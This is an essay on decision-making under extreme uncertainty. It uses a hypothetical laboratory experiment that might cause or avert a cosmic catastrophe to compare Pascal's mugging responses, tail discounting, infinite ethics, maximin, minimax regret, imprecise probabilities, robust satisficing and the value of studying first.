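The philosopher Bradley Monton defends treating sufficiently small probabilities as zero. He calls this Nicolausian discounting, after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed it in a letter of 1714. Beckstead and Thomas object that the advice depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. Suppose the laboratory ignores anything less likely than 10^−12. A catastrophe with a probability of 2 × 10^−12 counts if the laboratory treats it as one outcome, but not if the laboratory divides it into ten mechanisms with a probability of 2 × 10^−13 each, although the total danger is the same.

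Beckstead and Thomas suggest a better version, which they call tail discounting. We set aside the best and worst ends of the whole range of results and use them only to break ties, rather than ignoring unlikely outcomes one at a time. With a cut-off of one in a billion and q and r both around 10^−12, the laboratory would set aside both catastrophes and run the experiment for its ordinary benefit. It would also refuse to spend even one unit on a safeguard that removed q completely, since only a free safeguard would create a tie. This is more extreme than precaution with a spending limit, which allows modest spending on study.

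The rule also gives enormous importance to the cut-off. If q were slightly above one in a billion, the laboratory might have to spend vast sums to bring it just below, but would not have to spend anything to reduce it further. Nobody can estimate the probability of an undescribed effect accurately enough to know which side of the cut-off it falls on.

### Credences that fall as the stakes rise

In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, cited in the encyclopedia entry *Pascal's mugging*, the economist Robin Hanson suggested changing the probabilities instead. Others had proposed giving a low probability to any state of the world in which very many people are hurt. Hanson thought it might be more promising to assume that such states correlate little with what a random person claims to be able to cause.

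One reason is that few people can control the fate of many others. In a world of N people, the chance that a randomly chosen person has power over all the rest is about 1/N. The credence that the world contains N people and that this person controls their fate is therefore the chance of an N-person world divided by N. Multiplying by the N lives at stake leaves just the chance of an N-person world. Those chances add up to at most 1 over all values of N, so the expected number of deaths is finite.

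In the experiment, this reasoning would cancel the effect of going from one civilisation to a thousand. The possible loss is a thousand times larger, but ours is only one of a thousand civilisations that might have caused it, so q is a thousand times smaller. The same reasoning applies to humanity's own future. If 10^27 units are 10^25 lives of a hundred years each, and ten billion people are alive today, only one person in 10^15 lives at this early stage. Dividing the loss by 10^15 leaves 10^12 units, the same as the lives of the people alive now, and the experiment is worth running unless q exceeds r by more than one in a million.

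However, we have excellent evidence that we live early, since we have no long history of space settlement. To keep the reduction, we would have to conclude from our position alone that humanity's future is probably short, which many philosophers reject. Yudkowsky had a similar doubt about penalising hypotheses that would take a lot of computing to simulate. He conceded that such a penalty would solve the problem, but wondered whether we should then believe that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop.

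Another response is to stop applying the formal theory to such cases. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) treats the theory as a tool that people may set aside without being irrational, as they did for most of history. The laboratory could then ignore the figure of 10^30, but it would still need another way to decide and a rule for when to stop trusting the calculation.

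### Acting on the theory with the largest future

Unlimited stakes can also make it seem right to act on theories that are almost certainly false. Critics of strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should usually decide what we do, have drawn this conclusion from hypothetical cases. In one, a cosmic disaster is approaching, and humanity has time to build only one machine to stop it. Physicists are 99% sure of theory A, under which only machine A will work. If theory B is true, only machine B will work, but faster-than-light travel is possible and humanity's future is a million times larger.

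If the future is worth 10^27 units under theory A, building machine A has an expected value of just under 10^27 units. Building machine B has an expected value of 0.01 × 10^33, or 10^31 units, about ten thousand times as much. Someone who maximises expected value would therefore choose a 99% chance of extinction over a 1% chance.

This may seldom happen in practice, because most ways of keeping a civilisation alive work whatever the size of its future. But the same reasoning affects the laboratory's estimate of what is at stake. Suppose we give a one-in-a-billion chance to a theory under which effects can travel faster than light and 10^50 units are within reach. That possibility adds 10^41 units to the expected stakes, far more than the 10^30 under standard physics. Someone who counts tiny chances in full should then plan the experiment as though Ord's limit did not exist, and almost everything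 physicists know about the reach of an accident becomes irrelevant. This does not favour caution in particular, because a theory without that limit also allows a protective discovery to spread further.

### Infinite worlds

Bostrom considers a different problem in *Infinite Ethics* (2011). If the universe is infinite and has much the same contents everywhere, it already holds infinitely many happy and miserable lives. Adding 10^6 units to an infinite total, or subtracting 10^30, leaves it infinite. A person who judges acts by the total value of the world would therefore have to rate all her options equally good, which Bostrom calls infinitarian paralysis. On this view, the laboratory has no reason either to cancel the experiment or to run it. The caution argument relied on there being many civilisations, but if there are infinitely many, destroying all those within reach makes no difference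 to the total.

*Caring about possible people in far Worlds*, a forum post, reaches a similar result by reading "all possible civilisations" as broadly as possible. If we have nearly as much reason to care about existential catastrophes in merely possible worlds as in our own, and there are infinitely many such worlds, then nothing we do here seems to matter. A commenter replied that we can't affect those worlds, so we can safely leave them out of our decisions.

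The same reply might work for distant regions of our own universe. The laboratory could count only the difference its choice makes, rather than compare total values, and that difference is finite if the choice's effects have finite reach. But it would be rash to rule out an infinite difference completely, because some physicists speculate about new universes and our understanding of the laws of nature may be wrong.

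Beckstead and Thomas show that, given very weak further assumptions, fanatics must prefer any chance of an infinite good to any finite good. Their example is a future civilisation that could create a magnificent but finite utopia. Its members are almost certain, correctly, that infinite value is impossible. If they were fanatics, they would probably still spend nearly everything on looking for it, and keep looking however often they failed.

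Bostrom suggests that this may make little difference to what people should do now, an idea he calls an empirical stabilising assumption. A flourishing, long-lived civilisation has the best prospects of both finite and infinite value, so protecting it is a good policy either way. The argument is plausible for preventing nuclear war, but it doesn't help the laboratory much, because its members already want civilisation to survive and don't know whether running or cancelling the experiment makes that more likely.

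## How to choose when no probabilities can be defended

Nobody in the laboratory can say whether running or cancelling the experiment is safer, but they have to do one or the other. They cannot use expected value to decide unless they put numbers on q and r. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for this situation, some of which need no probabilities, while others use a range of them.

### The experiment in three states

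Three states of the world matter for the choice. In the first, no catastrophe depends on what the laboratory does. In the second, running the experiment causes a catastrophe. In the third, running it prevents one.

| | No catastrophe | Running causes it | Refraining fails to avert it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 10^6 | −10^30 | 10^6 |
| Refrain | 0 | 0 | −10^30 |

The maximin rule is to choose the option with the best worst case. If the laboratory leaves out the third state, the worst case is −10^30 for running and 0 for refraining, so maximin favours refraining. If it includes the third state, the worst case is −10^30 for both options, so they tie under maximin.

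Minimax regret measures how far each result falls short of the best one possible in the same state, and picks the option with the smallest maximum shortfall. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how this differs from maximin with Hansson's example of a dying lake. Adding iron acetate might save the lake but would harm the animals that drink from it. If the lake's death counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5, the worst case is −17 with treatment, since the lake may die anyway, and −12 without it. Maximin therefore favours doing nothing. But doing nothing might lose a lake that treatment would have saved, a regret of 7, while the greatest regret from treating it is 5, so minimax regret favours treatment. Hansson thinks maximin gives the truly precautionary answer, while Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to forgone benefits.

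In the laboratory's case, the greatest regret from running is 10^30 units, in the second state. The greatest regret from refraining is 10^30 + 10^6 units, in the third state, where the laboratory suffers the catastrophe and misses the benefit. Minimax regret therefore favours running, but only by 10^6 units. Without the third state, the greatest regret from refraining would be 10^6 units, and the rule would strongly favour refraining.

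Another rule, which Peterson proposed in 2003, removes any option with a non-zero probability of an outcome below some fixed limit. With two states, this removes running and leaves refraining, but with all three it removes both.

The verdict therefore depends on which possibilities the laboratory lists. Someone who lists how the experiment might go wrong, but not what cancelling it might lead to, will get a cautious answer without any evidence that caution is safer. Someone who lists only the first and third states will get the opposite answer just as easily. *The precautionary principle*, a paper on public decision-making, treats precaution mainly as guidance on how to set up a decision. People should compare each act with the feasible alternatives and include all its potential outcomes, even scientifically uncertain ones. On this view, the laboratory can be cautious by adding the missing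 possibilities to its table, and it doesn't need a special rule for choosing between the acts.

A defender of extreme caution may object that the catastrophes in the third state would be smaller. For example, the experiment might somehow help people to deflect an asteroid, but the asteroid would threaten only the Earth. If we replace −10^30 with −10^27 in the third state, both maximin and minimax regret favour refraining. However, the laboratory's results might stop a later team from accidentally starting vacuum decay, in which case refraining could lead to as great a loss as running the experiment. This story is far-fetched, but under a worst-case rule that does not matter. Anyone who wants to exclude it needs a reason that does not also exclude the unspecified danger from the experiment.

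### Gardiner's conditions for using maximin

Maximin is too cautious as a general rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of one option that pays 7 or 6 and another that pays 15 or 5. Maximin would select the first because its worst payoff is 6 rather than 5, even if the second were 99% likely to pay 15.

Gardiner (2006), drawing on the political philosopher John Rawls, therefore defends maximin only under four conditions:

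- Nobody can know how likely the outcomes are, or any such knowledge is extremely insecure.
- The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes are in some adequate sense realistic, so that only credible threats count.

Gardiner's everyday example is buying insurance. The premium is a modest loss that protects the buyer from a ruinous one she knows can happen. He thinks the conditions also fit the usual examples of precaution, such as climate change, where he takes people to be arguing over whether the conditions hold rather than over the principle.

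The laboratory meets the first condition. The second is less clear, because 10^6 years of healthy life is about 14,000 lifetimes of 70 years, which few people would call a small gain. Aldred interprets the condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them, and the loss of every civilisation within reach might qualify. But the second and third conditions together require the cautious option to guarantee an acceptable minimum. Once the third state is included, refraining does not guarantee this, because it could itself lead to the disaster it is meant to prevent.

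Gardiner's fourth condition is the hardest for an unspecified effect to meet. It is realistic to expect that a new experiment will do something nobody predicted, but much less realistic to expect that the effect will spread through empty space and destroy everyone it reaches. Without some evidence that the experiment could start a self-sustaining reaction, the second and third states must both be excluded, and the laboratory should run the experiment for its benefit. If there were evidence for the danger from running the experiment but not for the danger in the third state, only the third state would be excluded, and maximin would favour refraining.

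The first and fourth conditions are in some tension. To reject a threat as unrealistic, the laboratory must have some idea of how likely it is, but maximin is supposed to apply only when nobody has any idea. Both conditions can hold if the evidence is good enough to separate credible threats from fantasies but too poor to support probabilities for the credible ones. This may be true of some environmental dangers. But when a threat has no description, it's difficult to see what evidence could show whether it is credible.

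*There is no core to precaution* (2009) challenges Gardiner's claim that his principle matches our intuitions about the main examples. It argues that a few precautionary practices from navigation match them better, and that nobody can rank such practices from weak to strong. If this is right, the laboratory might do better to copy particular safeguards from dangerous industries than to look for one correct principle.

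*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* also separates two reasons for focusing on the worst case. Ambiguity aversion means deciding as if probabilities were unfavourable when we cannot assign sharp ones. Risk avoidance means giving extra weight to worse scenarios. Ambiguity aversion may not support cancelling the experiment. Physicists can learn more about the experiment's dangers than about the catastrophes it might avert, so r may be even vaguer than q. Someone who disliked vague probabilities would then have a reason to run the experiment. Risk avoidance gives extra weight to catastrophes whether we run the experiment or cancel it, so it doesn't favour either option by itself.

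### A range of probabilities

Treating q and r as completely unknown may go too far. The members of the laboratory might agree that both are below one in a million, but have no grounds for picking a more specific number. Philosophers represent this state of mind with imprecise probabilities, a set of all the probability assignments that the evidence does not rule out. The set can be pictured as a committee in which each member has exact values for q and r.

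Suppose q and r can each be anywhere between 0 and 10^−6. A committee member who puts q at 10^−6 and r at 0 thinks running the experiment is worse than refraining by about 10^24 units. A member who puts q at 0 and r at 10^−6 thinks it is better by the same amount.

*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) defends as plausible the maximality rule, which permits an option unless some alternative has a higher expected value according to every member of the committee. Here neither act is better on every admissible probability, so the laboratory may do either. Doubling the benefit would not change this. The limit of 10^−6 is arbitrary, but any shared upper limit above 10^−24 gives the same result.

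Mogensen's example is a choice between two charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends an average of about $7,500 to grant a critically ill child's wish. The Against Malaria Foundation distributes bednets, and the evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that it could achieve something as good as preventing a young child's death for between $757 and $3,197. Most people who want to do as much good as possible would choose the bednets. But because of the population effects Greaves described, buying bednets may slightly raise or lower the risk of human extinction, and even a minute change could outweigh the lives saved. Mogensen thinks the evidence about these effects is so poor that some reasonable probabilities favour granting wishes. If so, the maximality rule permits either donation.

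Mogensen admits that he cannot prove the set of probabilities should be this wide and relies on readers sharing his intuition. He is inclined to believe the usual conclusions about which charities are best, but knows of no satisfactory decision theory that supports them without understating our uncertainty. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, observes that Mogensen recommends imprecise probabilities more strongly than Greaves, who offers them only as an alternative. *Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen's Maximal cluelessness* argues that Mogensen still understates how little we know.

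The maximality rule can permit a series of choices that is foolish as a whole. Mogensen discusses an example from Adam Elga with two bets on the same claim. The first pays $15 if the claim is false and loses $10 if it is true, and the second does the reverse. Accepting both guarantees a gain of $5. But if the probability of the claim could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, each bet might have a negative expected value, so the rule permits refusing them one after the other. The rule could similarly permit the laboratory to spend a fortune on equipment and then cancel the experiment, although cancelling at the start would have been cheaper whatever the values of q and r.

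A stricter rule, known as Γ-maxmin, compares the lowest expected value that any committee member gives to each option. The lowest for running is 10^6 − 10^24 and the lowest for refraining is −10^24, so the rule favours running by 10^6 units. If the upper limit for q were 1% higher than the limit for r, the rule would favour refraining by about 10^22 units. The decision therefore depends on small differences between two limits that nobody can defend precisely. Mogensen also finds the rule too pessimistic to be a requirement of rationality, since it requires people to act as though the worst estimate were correct.

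### Doing acceptably across many models

People who plan for floods or climate change often look for a policy that does reasonably well in many possible futures. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) examines this approach, called robust satisficing. "Satisficing" means aiming for a result that is good enough instead of the best.

Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, use computers to compare policies in this way. They simulate many futures and record how far each policy falls short of the best one in each future. They then search for futures in which a promising policy fails, and revise the policies or the list of futures. In one study, Robalino and Lempert compared carbon taxes, subsidies for efficient technology, and a mixture of both across 1,611 combinations of assumptions. They found that the mixture could do better than taxes alone if people had varied preferences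 and could either learn about new technologies by using them or make them cheaper by producing more.

*Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, an article from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, describes how this process can reveal new options. Planners comparing a few flood walls may discover that a different layout would work better. The laboratory could likewise start by choosing between running and cancelling the experiment, and end up modifying it. But the process can only simulate dangers that somebody has modelled, so even a thousand simulations based on known physics would not include an effect outside it.

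The laboratory could apply robust satisficing to the three-state table by counting the states in which each option has an acceptable result. If a result of 0 or more is acceptable, running passes in the first and third states and refraining passes in the first and second, so they tie. But if somebody divides "running causes it" into ten different mechanisms, making twelve states, running passes in two and refraining in eleven. Refraining now looks far more robust, although the laboratory has learned nothing about the danger. Maximin and minimax regret do not have this fault, because dividing a state doesn't change an option's worst result or greatest regret.

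Mogensen and Thorstad raise the general problem behind this example. Counting every state equally looks like giving every state the same probability, although the method was meant for cases where nobody can assign probabilities. They see a possible answer if we count committee members instead of states. On some accounts of imprecise probability, the members are not rival candidates for the truth, so counting how many approve of an option differs from estimating how likely they are to be right. This answer does not work for states of the world, because exactly one of them is the true one.

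Counting committee members does not help much here either. If we spread them evenly over all values of q and r from 0 to 10^−6, just over half prefer running, by a margin of about one part in 10^18. If we raised the upper limit for q by 1%, a majority would prefer refraining.

Mogensen and Thorstad do find one good reason to count the members who accept an option rather than those who think it best. Suppose 40% of the committee prefer running at once and 60% prefer a study. If the laboratory proposes two nearly identical studies, the 60% may split evenly between them, and running would win with 40% of the first choices. Under approval voting, members support every option they find acceptable. Those who accept one study would presumably accept the other, so running would not win merely because the laboratory proposed two studies.

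### Possibilities missing from the table

The three-state table is incomplete, and no decision rule can fix that. It lists a size for each catastrophe, but a person who has not thought of an outcome does not know its size or even that it belongs in the table. She could add a final column headed "something else happens", but she could not rank the results in that column against the others, as maximin requires, or give their actual values, as minimax regret requires.

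Steele and Stefánsson observe that people learn where surprises are likely, so a decision-maker can judge how far to trust her decision table. A laboratory, for example, should trust its table less for a new kind of experiment than for a routine one. Such distrust is a reason to prefer plans that people can change after a surprise. However, inferring from past surprises that more will come does not show which option has more of them.

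Doing well in every listed future is a reason to expect an option to cope with unlisted futures only if they resemble the listed ones. A house built to withstand floods of every plausible height may still collapse in an earthquake. The resemblance is more likely to hold for a flood defence than for an experiment in unfamiliar physics. Mogensen and Thorstad mention the idea that an option that does well in all the listed futures will also cope with the missing ones, but they are not sure whether to endorse it.

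DiGiovanni argues that unawareness creates a deeper problem for impartial altruists, people who count the welfare of everyone affected, wherever and whenever they live. Someone who bets on a die is unaware of nearly all the precise paths it might take across the table, but she can ignore them because she cares only about which number comes up. An impartial altruist can't safely ignore the details she has failed to imagine, because they may enormously change the total welfare she cares about.

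*Should you go with your best guess?* considers whether people should form precise beliefs anyway or should sometimes treat the answer as indeterminate. If our estimates of long-run effects ought to be severely indeterminate, we may have no reason to consider most attempts to improve the far future good, bad or exactly neutral in expectation. Concern for all civilisations would then favour neither running nor cancelling in the laboratory's case.

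A weather forecast only slightly better than chance is still worth acting on, because forecasters can check thousands of forecasts. Nobody has ever checked a guess about how an action affected total welfare over billions of years, so it is hard to know whether such guesses are better than chance at all. But people also have reasons for acting besides impartial concern for the whole future. The laboratory can also consider the patients who would benefit from its results, the promises it has made, and whether the public has consented to the risk.

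Thorstad and Mogensen (2020), in *Heuristics for clueless agents*, distinguish the rationality of an act from that of the procedure used to choose it. They argue that people who are clueless about the long run can often rationally follow simple procedures that ignore it. Without such procedures, even everyday decisions could paralyse them. The laboratory could use one for its routine trials. It is less clear that the laboratory could use one for an unprecedented experiment, because the reason to trust a simple procedure is that it has worked well in similar cases.

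### Studying first and keeping the choice open

So far the laboratory has had to choose between running the experiment and never running it. Suppose it can instead study the experiment for a year and then decide. As in the earlier example, the study costs 20,000 units and delays a benefit worth 30,000 units.

A perfect study would yield 950,000 units if there was no danger. If the experiment would cause a catastrophe, the laboratory would discover this and cancel, losing only the 20,000 units. If the experiment was needed to avert a catastrophe, the laboratory would run it in time and again gain 950,000 units. The study's worst case is therefore a loss of 20,000 units and its greatest regret is 50,000, so it is the best choice under both maximin and minimax regret.

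The study also has a higher expected value than refraining on every admissible probability, so the maximality rule no longer permits cancelling at once. It still permits running at once, but only because q might be below about 5 × 10^−26, in which case the danger is too small to justify the study. Mogensen notes that a new option can change which of the old ones are permissible. The laboratory should therefore look for further options before concluding that every choice is permissible.

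A real study can miss a danger, and a catastrophe may happen while the laboratory waits. If both failures are possible, the worst-case rules, maximin and minimax regret, rank the study last, because it could end in the same catastrophe with 20,000 units already spent. This is a flaw in both rules, because they ignore that the study makes the catastrophe less likely, and the same reasoning would rule out paying for a smoke alarm that might fail.

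Comparing expected values gives a more sensible answer and does not require exact values for q and r. As before, let d be the chance that the study detects a real danger, and t the share of avertable catastrophes that strike during the delay. The laboratory will run the experiment after the study unless the study finds a danger. If q and r are large enough that we can ignore the ordinary costs and benefits, studying first is better than running at once when q × d is greater than r × t. It is better than refraining when q × (1 − d) is less than r × (1 − t). Studying first is therefore better than both when q/r lies between t/d and (1 − t)/(1 − d).

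| Chance of detecting a real danger, d | Share of avertable catastrophes that strike during the delay, t | Studying first beats both if q/r is between |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 0.2 and 1.04 |
| 50% | 1% | 0.02 and 1.98 |
| 90% | 1% | about 0.01 and 9.9 |
| 50% | 30% | 0.6 and 1.4 |
| 5% | 10% | No such value |

With a 50% chance of detection and a 1% chance of being too late, for example, the laboratory should study first if q is between a fiftieth of r and almost twice r. The laboratory may be able to defend a range for this ratio even if it has no idea whether both credences are around 10^−8 or 10^−18. If q is above the range, the study is too likely to miss the danger for a clean result to justify running the experiment. If q is below it, the delay adds more risk than the study removes. A committee that allows every value from 0 to 10^−6 for each credence includes ratios both above and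 below the range, so the maximality rule permits all three options.

Alan Randall's account of precaution also favours remedies that are likely to produce further evidence. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he would accept a weaker threat and less evidence as grounds for them. A danger too vague to justify cancelling the experiment could therefore still justify a cheap study, unless the study had little chance of finding anything.

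Waiting is also easier to reverse. A laboratory cannot undo vacuum decay once its experiment has started it, but if it waits, it can still run the experiment next year, provided that the catastrophe the experiment might have averted has not happened by then. Rosenhead and colleagues, whose work Mogensen and Thorstad discuss, measured the robustness of a first step by the share of acceptable long-run plans that it leaves open. Suppose there are four plans: running the experiment as designed, running a modified version, running it after building better safeguards, and never running it. Running it now or permanently dismantling the equipment leaves one plan in four, while doing a study first leaves all four. This measure is only a rough guide because it treats each plan as equally likely to be the one the laboratory will want.

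The choice also has to stay open in practice. If the specialists leave during the year or the funding expires, a delay amounts to cancelling. If the laboratory spends so much on preparing the trial that nobody dares to stop it, a delay amounts to going ahead. Steel warns that uncertainty must not lead to continual delay in acting against a serious threat. Without a fixed end, the study may also become Munthe's black hole.

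Studying first fails most clearly when the study is itself the risky act. A small trial makes sense for a drug, because a low dose usually does less harm than a high one, but it makes less sense for a process that spreads without limit once it has started. A trial too small to start the process may reveal nothing, and a larger one may destroy everyone. The laboratory should then only do calculations and look for similar events in nature. Even research on paper can be dangerous if it shows someone else how to cause the catastrophe. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) argues that studying existential risk could increase other catastrophic risks, for instance if people misuse the findings to justify dangerous emergency measures.

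Someone who chooses by the maximality rule or Γ-maxmin cannot assume that more study is better, even when it is free and harmless. Mogensen cites a result by Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele that the maximality rule sometimes allows people with imprecise probabilities to turn down free information, and that Γ-maxmin may even require them to pay to avoid it. Many philosophers would count this against the rules.

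Delay may also have effects nobody has thought of. Some, such as changes in whom the technicians meet, involve only simple cluelessness and give no reason to hurry or to wait. Others are harder to dismiss. A rival team might use the year to run the experiment without safeguards, or a discovery that depended on the results might come too late. With such possibilities open, the laboratory cannot put a firm upper limit on t, so it cannot show that studying first is better than running the experiment at once. A review on paper before the equipment is ready would avoid most of this difficulty, but it would mainly find dangers that existing theory can describe.
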